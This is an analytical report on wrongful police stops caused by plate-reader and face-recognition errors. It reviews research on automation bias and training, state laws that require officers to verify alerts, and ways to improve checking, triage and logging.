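The Institute for Justice searched news reports and court records for wrongful stops that plate readers led to, and counted at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. Officers pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two-thirds of them. The accompanying list has since grown to 37 entries. It covers only fixed cameras, so it excludes Green's case and any other that began with a reader on a patrol car.

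The institute attributes about a third of the 27 cases to machine error and the rest to people who entered the wrong information or misunderstood what the cameras had recorded. This split depends on how one classifies cases with several causes. The list describes the Plymouth stop as a misread, but a Flock executive told The Drive that the software had found exactly the characters police had asked for.

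Some entries don't involve a failure to verify an alert before a stop. Roseville's entry is a two-year total of misreads, none of which led to a stop, according to its police. In at least six other entries, police used camera records to look for a suspect and settled on the wrong car or person. San Diego officers, for example, were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. The system found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away during the attempt, and officers arrested all three people in it, one of whom spent nearly a month in jail.

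In Colorado, officers put three drivers' plates on a hot list by mistake, and police then stopped each driver repeatedly. An officer who discovered the mistake at the first stop could let the driver go, but the same entry would still alert the next officer. Getting the entry removed after the first stop would have prevented further alerts.

The institute is suing San Jose and Norfolk, Virginia, over their camera networks, so it has an interest in finding errors. But it gives a source for each entry and says its total is probably an undercount. The only place it found that regularly publishes such errors is Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert.

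Oak Park's figure is more useful than the list for judging verification because it compares wrongful stops with all stops that followed alerts. It suggests that officers were still making stops based on many false alerts. But the institute doesn't give the number of stops, and a third of six stops would be much weaker evidence than a third of 600. The figure also leaves out alerts that officers rejected, so it can't show what share of false alerts they caught.

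### The cases that reach the news

The institute's figure probably overstates how often police draw guns during wrongful stops, because a family held at gunpoint is more likely to sue or speak to a reporter than a driver who loses ten minutes. Suppose officers make 1,000 wrongful stops and draw guns in 100 of them. If 75 of those 100 stops become public, but only 45 of the other 900 do, officers will have drawn guns in 75 of the 120 known cases. That is 63 percent, close to the institute's figure, although the true rate in this example is 10 percent.

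All three incidents described in detail involved people who accepted a false alert, as did most of the cases on the list. Ignored alerts rarely become public, so this doesn't show that officers accept false alerts more often than they ignore true ones. If police made 100 wrongful stops and ignored 1,000 true alerts, and one in ten of the stops but only one in 1,000 of the ignored alerts became public, the public record would contain ten wrongful stops and one ignored alert.

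An ignored alert is most likely to come to light if the car is later involved in a serious crime and someone searches the log, much as accident investigators uncovered the missed air traffic alerts. Police departments could look for ignored alerts before that happens. Los Angeles could take the 4,575 plates for which officers recorded no action, find out which cars were still stolen when the alert arrived, and trace what happened to them afterwards. That would show the consequences of the missed alerts, but not why officers let the cars go.

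## What training changes and what it does not

San Francisco had taught its officers to read a car's plate before acting on an alert, but Sergeant Kim still stopped Denise Green without reading her full plate. Training can teach officers how to operate a system, how often and in what ways it errs, and how to check its alerts. An officer may learn one of these without the others. The Plymouth officers knew how to look up the number in their alert, but they may not have known that the small digits on a Range Rover's plate were part of its number.

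### Hearing about errors and meeting them

Letting officers experience a system's mistakes during training seems to work better than only warning them that it makes some. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft's life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid overlooked two of ten faults for half of the students and handled all ten correctly for the rest.

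In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to respond before the fault became extremely serious, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well, presumably because both had now experienced a failure.

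However, seeing the aid overlook faults taught students to keep watch when it was silent, but not to question its diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the final fault, 74 percent of the students accepted its answer, with little difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

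If police respond in the same way, showing officers stolen cars that a plate reader missed won't make them check its alerts more carefully. They would need to practise on false alerts, probably of more than one kind. An officer who has practised only on misreads might still trust a stale record, though that is an inference from the spacecraft experiments.

Seeing an aid make one wrong diagnosis can make people less likely to accept a later one. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a similar simulation with 88 students, who had all first passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail.

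Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong answer, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of the five apparently hadn't taken it in properly. A dispatcher could likewise open the photograph of a plate and fail to notice the wrong digit, but the computer's log would still show a completed check.

Far fewer students accepted the last wrong diagnosis in this experiment than in Bahner's. The qualifying test may partly explain this, since people who can do a task unaided are better able to notice a machine's mistakes. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and neither tested that explanation.

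Both experiments also left out the risk of ignoring true alerts, which worries police when alerts are poor. The students had to deal with every fault, so those who distrusted the aid could only check it more carefully, whereas a patrol officer can ignore an alert. Showing recruits many false alerts might therefore make them check better, ignore more true alerts, or both. To find out, a department would have to measure how often recruits accept false alerts and how often they ignore true ones after the course.

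The effects may also fade, which the study couldn't show because the students were tested within hours of encountering the failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The spacecraft results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since early experience of a failure made wrong acceptances rarer but didn't stop them.

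### Practice at comparing faces

Knowing that an alert may be wrong doesn't help an officer who can't tell two faces apart. *Feedback training for facial image comparison* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 84 students judged 40 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person. After each answer, half of the students learned whether they were right while the faces were still on the screen. The accuracy of these students rose from 82 percent on the first eight pairs to 92 percent on the last eight. Students without feedback began and ended at 85 percent, so practice alone did not improve accuracy.

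A second experiment tested whether feedback would help with new faces. The researchers screened 1,440 students and chose 112 who were either very good or very poor at matching faces. Half got feedback on 168 pairs, and then everyone judged unfamiliar faces in ordinary photographs from the internet, without feedback. Poor matchers who had received feedback did better than those who hadn't, and nearly as well as the good matchers, who gained nothing from it. Feedback might therefore help a department most if it first tested its staff and trained those who did badly, although the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

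Professional courses have a weaker record. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) tested people before and after four courses and compared them with people who took unrelated or ineffective training. Two one-hour online courses didn't make students more accurate. A half-day course didn't help 204 staff at an Australian government agency either, yet 93 percent of them believed they had improved. Such a course could do harm, because staff who think they have become experts may check less carefully.

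The fourth course lasted three days and trained 32 people from a British police service. They improved on two tests and reached 93 percent on one of them, which used clear studio photographs taken minutes apart. But on a test that resembled their casework, with poorer images sometimes taken years apart, they scored 72 percent after the course, and the comparison group scored 71 percent. The casework test had only 24 pairs, so it could have missed a small gain but not a large one.

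All of the courses included exercises with feedback but didn't produce the gains White's students made, perhaps because they gave too little feedback or spread it among too much other material. Towler and colleagues reviewed 11 courses and found that all of them taught facial anatomy and how to compare features one by one. Fewer than half taught that matching unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two mentioned research on error rates.

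### Feedback when false alerts are rare

In White's experiments, half the pairs in each test were mismatches. Feedback may have the opposite effect when mismatches are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who got feedback after every answer missed more rare targets than people who got none. Most of the feedback confirms there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare targets are and demand stronger evidence before reporting one. In a face-matching experiment by Papesh and others, cited by Caruso, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants received feedback.

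Telling an operator the outcome of every alert from a very accurate facial recognition system could make the next false alert harder to spot.

Officers on the street also get lopsided feedback, because when they let someone go, they rarely learn whether the alert was correct. They can learn from experience that they accept too many false alerts, but they seldom find out that they reject true ones.

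In 2007, Wolfe and others tried seven ways to reduce misses, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked. The researchers interrupted long runs of searches that had rare targets and no feedback with short bursts that had common targets and feedback after each answer. People then found more of the rare targets, but also reported more targets that weren't there.

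Becker and colleagues built on this idea in the letter searches described earlier. In their first experiment, 102 students did 250 ordinary searches, 10 percent of which contained the target, plus 50 extra searches with feedback. Some students got the extra searches in one burst, with a target in half of them. Others got them scattered through the session, with a target in every one. Both arrangements helped students find more of the rare targets, and false reports stayed below 2.2 percent. A later experiment by the same group suggests that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the benefit.

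For a dispatcher whose alerts are nearly all true, the equivalent would be a short set of practice alerts in the middle of a shift, half of them false. Wolfe's result suggests watching for whether the dispatcher starts rejecting true alerts as a side effect, which might happen. In Roseville, where true alerts were rarer than false ones, it would be better to practice with extra true alerts.

### Planted tests, and what a Blue Watchlist measures

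Airports already plant test items in ordinary work. In threat image projection, the X-ray software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, since real bombs are so rare. The method is also used to score screeners. In the United States, according to Becker and colleagues, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

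*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting items did not improve sensitivity (the share of targets that people find) compared with having two people screen each image. Planted items also need to resemble real targets, as Becker's letter searches showed, so a planted misread would probably do little to prepare a dispatcher for a stale record.

Police could test plate alerts in a similar way. The software could take a real photograph of a plate, change one character in the accompanying text and send the result to a dispatcher as an ordinary alert. It would have to reveal the test before the dispatcher alerted any patrol officers. Suppose a dispatcher handles 50 alerts a week, and 1 percent of them are false. Adding five planted alerts a week would raise the false share to 10 percent, and the department would learn how many of the planted alerts the dispatcher caught.

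A reliable score would require many planted false alerts. A dispatcher who misses 5 percent of false alerts has a 36 percent chance of catching all of 20 planted ones (0.95²⁰), while one who misses 20 percent has about a 1 percent chance. Twenty tests can therefore expose a very poor checker, but they can't certify a good one, because a dispatcher who misses 10 percent would still get a perfect score about one time in eight.

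British police plant faces too, but the test described earlier measures only the system. Police staff join a watchlist, which the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) calls a "Blue Watchlist", and walk past the camera. The true recognition rate is the share of those walks for which the system correctly sends an alert, whatever the operator then decides. An operator who accepted all of these correct alerts without looking would make no mistakes on them.

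To test the operator, police would have to show the volunteer's face beside a watchlist picture of someone similar and see whether the operator rejected the match. This would be harder to arrange than changing a character on a plate, because the person in the picture would have to resemble the volunteer about as closely as in the software's own false matches.

### What police departments require

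Los Angeles police staff take a two-hour online course on plate readers and must pass a quiz. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General says the course covers what the system does, how to use it and current policy. Staff don't have to take it again, although the department encourages them to attend free training from the equipment's suppliers.

Officers must complete the course before searching the plate databases. An officer in a patrol car receives alerts without searching, and the Inspector General's review describes no separate course on verifying them. A quiz on the department's rule about trying to verify alerts would show only whether officers knew the rule, and Kim would probably have passed it.

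Oakland paid more attention to who would receive the alerts. In Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), a report from a conference on police operations centres, Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza says he had seen other agencies introduce large numbers of alerts without considering the work they would create. Oakland gave access first to administrators and investigators, then to street teams and patrol. It eventually trained about 350 of its 500 operational officers. Urquiza says the department never had to reverse a step for lack of resources.

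This approach protects officers from overload and gives a department time to find bad records or badly placed cameras before hundreds of officers form an opinion of the system. It is unknown whether the approach made officers better at checking alerts, because Police1 does not describe what the course taught or report their accuracy before or after it.

Oakland also kept stolen-car alerts away from patrol. The department's annual report describes these alerts as deactivated, but Urquiza says they stayed active in its Real-Time Operation Center, where staff reviewed them. Both accounts could be right if "deactivated" means that patrol officers don't receive them. The centre's staff learned to recognise stolen cars whose movements suggested robberies or car break-ins, and they passed those on as priorities. They once noticed such a car when no team was free. When it reappeared the next day,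 they assigned a team, which arrested three people after a robbery.

That is on-the-job learning, which is easier when a few people see many alerts than when many people see a few each. But they learn to choose which true alerts matter most, which doesn't necessarily make them better at noticing false ones.

Under the College of Policing's minimum requirements for live facial recognition, forces should record the true recognition rate and the false alert rate and report both to the senior officer responsible. The College also wants alerts to arrive fast enough for officers to respond. None of these figures measures how careful an operator is.

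### When the system changes

When departments replace their cameras and software, officers bring their opinions of the old system to the new one. The spacecraft experiments kept the same aid throughout, so they offer only indirect evidence about what happens after such a change.

Trust in an aid recovers slowly after a failure. Reichenbach's students rated their trust in the aid as they worked. Among those who worked with it longest, an early failure caused a sharp fall in trust that was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust rose over the next ten but stayed below that of students who hadn't seen an early failure. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more strongly than successes do.

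Whether officers' distrust of an old system carries over to a new one may depend on what exactly they distrust. Bahner's students judged the aid's alarms and diagnoses separately, and bad experience with the alarms didn't make them doubt the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues note that Muir and Moray had earlier found that distrust did spread from one function to another. An officer may be more willing to give a replacement camera a fair chance if they distrusted only the old, badly placed one than if they had concluded that plate readers don't work.

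A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an officer has learned the outcome of 100 alerts from an old reader, of which 29 were true, and that 90 percent of alerts from its replacement are true. If the officer lumps all this experience together, then after *n* outcomes from the new reader the officer's estimate of its precision will be

(29 + 0.9*n*) / (100 + *n*).

This passes 50 percent after 53 outcomes. At one alert every two days, about the average for a Los Angeles patrol car, that takes 15 weeks if the officer follows up every alert, or a year if the officer follows up only 29 percent. But if the officer gives the old record only as much weight as ten alerts, six outcomes are enough, which takes less than two weeks of following up every alert. Training could help by explaining what has changed and showing officers results from the new system, so they don't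 have to find out for themselves.

New officers may instead trust alerts too much. The students in Reichenbach's study trusted the aid highly after a short practice session in which it was always right, even though the researchers had warned them that it wasn't perfect. Vendor demonstrations that contain only correct alerts could have the same effect on recruits. The London officers readily accepted their first facial recognition alerts, which is consistent with this, though briefings had also encouraged them to do so.

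Experience doesn't reliably prevent too much trust in automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. If a department pairs every recruit with a veteran, both may therefore trust a good system too much, or the recruit may pick up the veteran's distrust of an old one.

### Can training make up for poor alerts?

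Up to a point it can, because a better check stops more of the false alerts. As before, let *p* be precision and *m* the share of false alerts that the check misses, and assume that every true alert passes. The share of true alerts among those that reach officers is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

For this to be at least 90 percent, *m* can be no higher than *p* / (9(1 − *p*)), so the check has to be better when precision is lower.

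| Precision before the check | Highest miss rate that still makes 90% of passed alerts true |
|---|---|
| 80% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 29% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 0.5% |

In White's first experiment, feedback cut errors by a little more than half, from 18 to 8 percent. Suppose unusually successful training halved a dispatcher's miss rate from 9 to 4.5 percent. With 29 percent precision, the share of alerts passed to officers that were true would rise from 82 to 90 percent. With 4 percent precision, it would rise from 32 to 48 percent, so most of the alerts that reached officers would still be false.

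Training also does not change the number of alerts. When 4 percent of alerts are correct, a dispatcher has to reject 24 false alerts for every true one, and training in more careful checking may make each check take longer. Practice with photographs cannot help dispatchers spot an outdated record.

*Humans and Automation* attributes people's neglect of automated systems largely to false alarms, which often arise because the people who balanced false alarms against misses didn't consider how rare the real event was. A department can reduce false alarms by raising a match threshold or removing a badly kept list, but it will then miss some wanted people or cars. The College of Policing warns forces not to pursue a high recognition rate so single-mindedly that they can't manage the resulting false alerts.

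## Rules that require human confirmation, and ways to make it work

At least six American states now require police to check a plate alert before a stop: Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. Many more have laws on plate readers. State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026) cites a count of at least 28, and Land Line's *Your truck is on camera. Who gets to track it?* (2026) cites a count of 24. In the smaller count, about 18 states limit how long agencies can store the data, and at least seven regulate police use. Connecticut's restrictions took effect on 1 October 2026, and Chen (2026) discusses their effect on privacy in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*.

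### What the six laws require

Under Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), in force since 30 March 2026, an alert alone doesn't justify a stop. The officer must either develop an independent reason for the stop or both check that the plate on the car matches the image on the reader and confirm "by other means" that the number is in a permitted database. Montana Code Annotated's *Use of license plate reader prohibited* (2025) and New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* contain almost the same rule. New Hampshire's was due to be repealed on 1 January 2027, but New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1059* (2026), which the governor signed on 28 May, cancelled the repeal.

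The other three laws don't expressly require a separate check of the record. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026) requires an officer or another authorised user to visually confirm that the plate number, issuing state and other vehicle characteristics match the alert. Kentucky's *Automated license plate reader*, in force since 15 July 2026, requires an officer or dispatcher to confirm that the scanned plate matches the alert. Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, enacted in 2025, requires either an independent reason for the stop or a match between the vehicle and the database used to generate the alert.

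| State | What someone must compare | Separate check of the record | Usual limit on keeping plate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Scanned plate with alert | No | 90 days |
| Montana | Plate on car with reader's image | Yes | Set by agency policy |
| New Hampshire | Plate on car with reader's image, and image with list | Yes | 3 minutes |
| Oregon | Plate, issuing state and vehicle with alert | No | 30 days |
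| Virginia | Plate or vehicle characteristics with database | No | 21 days |
| Washington | Plate on car with reader's image | Yes | 21 days |

Taken literally, the first of Washington's two checks can't catch a misread, because it compares the car's plate with the reader's photograph of that same plate. The two match even when the software has read the plate wrongly. The comparison does show when an officer is following the wrong car. The second check, against a database, reveals a misread only if the officer looks up the number on the car. In Plymouth, officers looked up the number in the alert. New Hampshire's rule can catch a misread because officers must also compare the image with the number on the list, though they need only "attempt" it.

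Virginia's wording has a different weakness, because it lets an officer confirm the plate "or identifying characteristics". An officer could therefore satisfy the rule by matching a silver saloon of the right make without reading its plate. Checking the car against the database that produced the alert also won't reveal that the entry is outdated. Individual departments can demand more, as the Virginia State Police order described earlier does.

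In Montana, New Hampshire, Virginia and Washington, officers can also skip these checks if they find another reason for the stop. For example, an officer behind a flagged car may see it change lanes without signalling, which can justify a traffic stop. The officer may still approach the driver as a suspected car thief because of an alert that nobody has checked.

An Arizona bill would require officers to check an alert against a central police database "if practicable". This allows for the fact that an officer in traffic can't always look something up, but a busy officer could also use it to excuse almost any unchecked stop.

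### What happens if nobody checks

Virginia bars prosecutors from using evidence that police obtained by breaking the rule. Washington does the same when police broke it knowingly. Excluding evidence gives police a reason to check alerts, but it does little for an innocent driver, because there is usually no evidence to exclude. Washington's law also lets an injured person sue for damages and possibly recover legal fees, which is more useful to someone whom police held at gunpoint because of a false alert.

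Oregon's law lets people sue vendors who misuse their data, but that right doesn't cover an officer's failure to check an alert. OPB's *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (2026) quotes Ky Fireside, who served on a workgroup about the readers, as saying that a case against a vendor would need powerful lawyers willing to work on contingency.

Even if an officer checks the plate and the record correctly, an innocent person who has borrowed the car may still be stopped. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), as the Brennan Center explains, the US Supreme Court let an officer stop a truck because its registered owner's licence had been revoked. The officer had no information that somebody else was driving.

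### The FBI's procedure and the European rule

Many hot list entries come from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which has its own procedure called hit confirmation. Officers who get a match must ask the agency that made the entry whether the theft report or warrant is still active and whether they have found the right car or person. The agency has ten minutes to reply to an urgent request and an hour for a routine one.

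This does check the record, but officers only have to complete it before they arrest someone or seize a car, so they can pull the car over first. A driver with an outdated entry can therefore already be in handcuffs at the roadside when the answer arrives. Waiting for the answer before stopping the car would be difficult, since a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers five miles in ten minutes. Roseville avoids some of this problem by asking its dispatchers to contact the other agency before officers go looking for the car.

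Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover plate readers, which identify vehicles. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for these biometric systems.

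Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because the training experiments showed that people who know a system makes mistakes may still accept its answer. The requirement that two people verify a match "separately" may be more useful, if the second person doesn't see what the first decided.

### Can a required check make a bad system acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. He argues that most research finds people can't reliably do what these policies require. The policies then make faulty systems look safe, he says, so agencies adopt the systems without fixing them, and vendors and officials can blame a junior employee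 for failures.

Flock's response to the Range Rover stop, that spotting the extra digits was the officer's job, fits the last part of this argument.

A strict check seems more likely to stop false plate alerts before they reach officers on the street than to catch errors in many of the decisions that concern Green. A dispatcher can see that a plate's last digit is a 2, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. Face matching falls between these tasks because it has a correct answer, but people often get it wrong.

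Evidence from Roseville supports both arguments. Police there say that none of 1,011 misreads led to a stop, but the department relied for two years on cameras whose alerts were wrong about seven times in ten.

Green would let agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify the use in writing, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and wait for public review and approval. For a plate reader, the agency could test dispatchers on a few hundred photographs with known answers and publish how many false alerts they accept and how many true ones they reject. The six state laws require an officer to check an alert, but none requires a test of how well officers do this.

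The department would have to repeat the pre-launch test during ordinary work. Dispatchers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than they are at four in the morning, and the camera may start misreading a new plate design a year after launch.

### Why another checker may add little

Suppose two people review every alert, and each misses 10 percent of the false ones. If they work independently, only 1 percent of false alerts get past both (0.1 × 0.1). But if the second person always trusts the first, the full 10 percent that the first misses get through.

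More generally, let *m* be the share of false alerts that each person misses when actually checking, and *d* the share of cases in which the second person simply accepts the first person's answer. The share of false alerts that pass both is then

*m*(*d* + (1 − *d*)*m*).

In a trial in Vallejo, California, 37 percent of alerts from fixed readers and 35 percent of those from mobile readers were misreads, according to the Brennan Center. At the fixed-reader rate, a thousand alerts would include about 370 misreads. The example below uses that figure, but its miss rates are invented.

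| How often the second person accepts the first's answer | Share of misreads that pass both | Misreads passed per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 4 |
| Half the time | 5.5% | 20 |
| Nine times in ten | 9.1% | 34 |
| Always | 10% | 37 |

Two people can make the same mistakes even if neither relies on the other's judgment, because some photographs are hard for everyone. Suppose one false alert in ten has a blurred picture, and each person misses 82 percent of those but only 2 percent of the clear ones. Each person then misses 10 percent of false alerts overall. Both miss the same alert 6.8 percent of the time, nearly seven times the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent. In this example, a better photograph would prevent more mistakes than a third reviewer.

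Requiring agreement also loses more true alerts. If each person wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, independently, almost 10 percent never reach an officer.

A department can often catch more false alerts by having two people check different things rather than the same thing. Suppose 100 false alerts consist of 70 misreads and 30 outdated records. If both people check only the plate, and each misses 10 percent of the misreads, about one misread and all 30 outdated records get through, for a total of 31. If one person checks the plate and the other checks the record, with the same miss rate, seven misreads and three outdated records get through, for a total of 10.

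Sharing the checks between a dispatcher and an officer works only if both know who is doing what, which the officers who stopped Denise Green did not. If a dispatcher says only "confirmed", the officer can't tell which checks remain. It is clearer to say, "I've compared the photograph with the entry, but I haven't confirmed the record."

### Sending fewer and better alerts

Raising the match threshold is the quickest way to cut false alerts from face recognition because it requires no training. At Soho and Romford, raising it from 0.55 to 0.61 would have prevented nine wrongful stops and lost two correct matches. Of the alerts between those thresholds that led to identity checks, only 18 percent were correct. The choice of threshold depends on whether these extra alerts are worth pursuing, which a department can't tell from the precision of all its alerts combined.

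Plate readers could alert only on exact matches, but then police would lose the leads that partial numbers provide, and the Range Rover might have triggered an alert anyway. Labelling partial matches clearly and requiring the complete number before a stop would keep those leads and warn officers that the entry may not be the whole plate.

Removing outdated entries prevents errors that careful reading can't catch. Washington tells agencies to check for list updates at least every 24 hours, and Montana and Virginia have similar rules. These rules only limit the delay in copying a correction after it has been made. Suppose an agency takes three days to cancel a stolen-car entry after recovering the car. With daily updates, another department would keep the old entry for about three and a half days on average. Switching to hourly updates would shorten that by less than half a day, while getting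 the first agency to cancel the entry on the day it recovers the car would shorten it by much more.

New Hampshire tells officers to update the hot list by hand during a shift when they learn that a bulletin has been cancelled. Oregon requires each entry on a department's own hot list to include its purpose and the name of the person who added it, so anyone who finds a mistake knows whom to ask. Automatic expiry would remove forgotten entries without anyone having to notice them, but it would also drop stolen cars that are still missing unless the agency renewed their entries.

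Merging duplicate alerts should mainly reduce overload. Los Angeles's 50,180 alerts came from 5,911 plates, so showing one alert per plate would have cut the number by 88 percent. The merged alert would still have to show the latest sighting. Evidence on repeated clinical reminders makes merging look promising, although police, unlike clinicians, are tracking moving targets. Merging also wouldn't help a driver whose plate produces only one false alert.

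Ranking alerts can help when there are too many to handle. Oakland averaged ten felony-vehicle alerts and 1,700 stolen-plate alerts a day, so taking the felony alerts first would make sense even if they were less accurate. Suppose a correct felony alert is worth 20 times as much as a correct stolen-plate alert. If 30 percent of felony alerts and 90 percent of stolen-plate alerts are true, a felony alert is still worth more than six times as much on average, before counting the harm from mistakes.

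But officers are also more likely to draw guns for a serious felony, so they should check a high-ranked alert sooner but no less carefully. London operators sometimes let a high similarity score influence their decision to stop someone, and a red "priority" label might have the same effect. Still, the nurses' quick responses to critical alarms suggest that people can use a ranking well.

### Making the check easier to do well

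Showing the photograph beside the full entry, including the make, model, colour and issuing state, would let an officer compare the car with the record on one screen. This would have made it easier to notice that the car was a burgundy Lexus and the record described a grey GMC truck. It would also let a dispatcher make most of the comparisons in Oregon's law without opening another program.

The arrangement could backfire if the alert's plate number sits next to the picture, because the laboratory experiments suggest that people find it hard to disregard an answer shown with the evidence. A department could show the dispatcher the photograph without the alert's number, have them type the full plate, and let the software compare that entry with the hot list. Typing takes longer, and someone can still misread a blurred B, but a dispatcher who typed 34 10 DTM would have exposed the Plymouth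 mistake. The typed number could then be used to search the state database, so that officers don't accidentally look up the misread number. The face experiments support judging the pictures first, but they don't show how well this would work for plates or how much time it would take.

In central triage, dispatchers or analysts review alerts before patrol officers see them. These reviewers aren't driving while they check, and they see enough alerts to notice when one camera keeps making the same mistake. Roseville and Oakland both use versions of this system. It shifts the checking to other people without reducing the total amount, much as verified response to burglar alarms passed most of the false alarms from police to guards.

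State law affects how much work triage can save patrol officers. Kentucky expressly allows a dispatcher to make the visual check, and Oregon allows any authorised user to do it. Montana, New Hampshire, Virginia and Washington require the officer to make the check, so triage there adds an earlier check that the officer may be tempted to rely on. New Hampshire also restricts the transmission of plate records so tightly that sending the photograph to a dispatcher may be illegal.

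### Recording what happened to every alert

A department needs to log outcomes to tell whether any other remedy has worked, though logging doesn't immediately stop false alerts. State laws require useful counts but leave large gaps. Washington will require agencies to report alerts and the matches that led to stops or arrests, beginning by 1 December 2027. Virginia requires reports of the number of stops that followed alerts, the reasons for the alerts, and details such as the drivers' race and age. In Oregon, vendors must supply a monthly count of alerts, and agencies must publish it or give the public access within two days.

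None of those counts separates wrongful stops from correct ones. A department that reported 1,000 alerts and 100 stops might have stopped 100 wanted cars, or 50 wanted cars and 50 others. New Hampshire comes closest to making that distinction. Its agencies must report how many matches identified wanted vehicles or people and led to stops, and how many ended in searches, releases, arrests or other outcomes. They don't have to report why an officer rejected an alert before a stop.

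In a better log, the checker would choose between a misread, an outdated record, a correct alert that nobody had time to pursue, and a car that officers couldn't find. The log should not fill in "no action taken" automatically, which the Los Angeles software does. Officers could still pick whichever answer is quickest, so a supervisor would need to recheck a sample, including alerts that the checker rejected. This needn't take long in a small city. Rechecking all 1,427 of Roseville's photographs, at two minutes each, would have taken about 48 hours over two years.

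Privacy rules can prevent a supervisor from rechecking an alert, because the supervisor needs the photograph to judge whether the first person was right. Virginia and Washington generally require police to delete plate data after 21 days, so a recheck there would have to happen within that time. Kentucky lets police keep data longer for audits and training, but they must remove the plate numbers from training material, which would make it useless for practising on misreads. New Hampshire requires police to delete the record within three minutes unless the alert leads to an arrest or meets another exception. Whoever rejects a false alert there has to write down the reason almost immediately, because nobody will be able to check the plate again.
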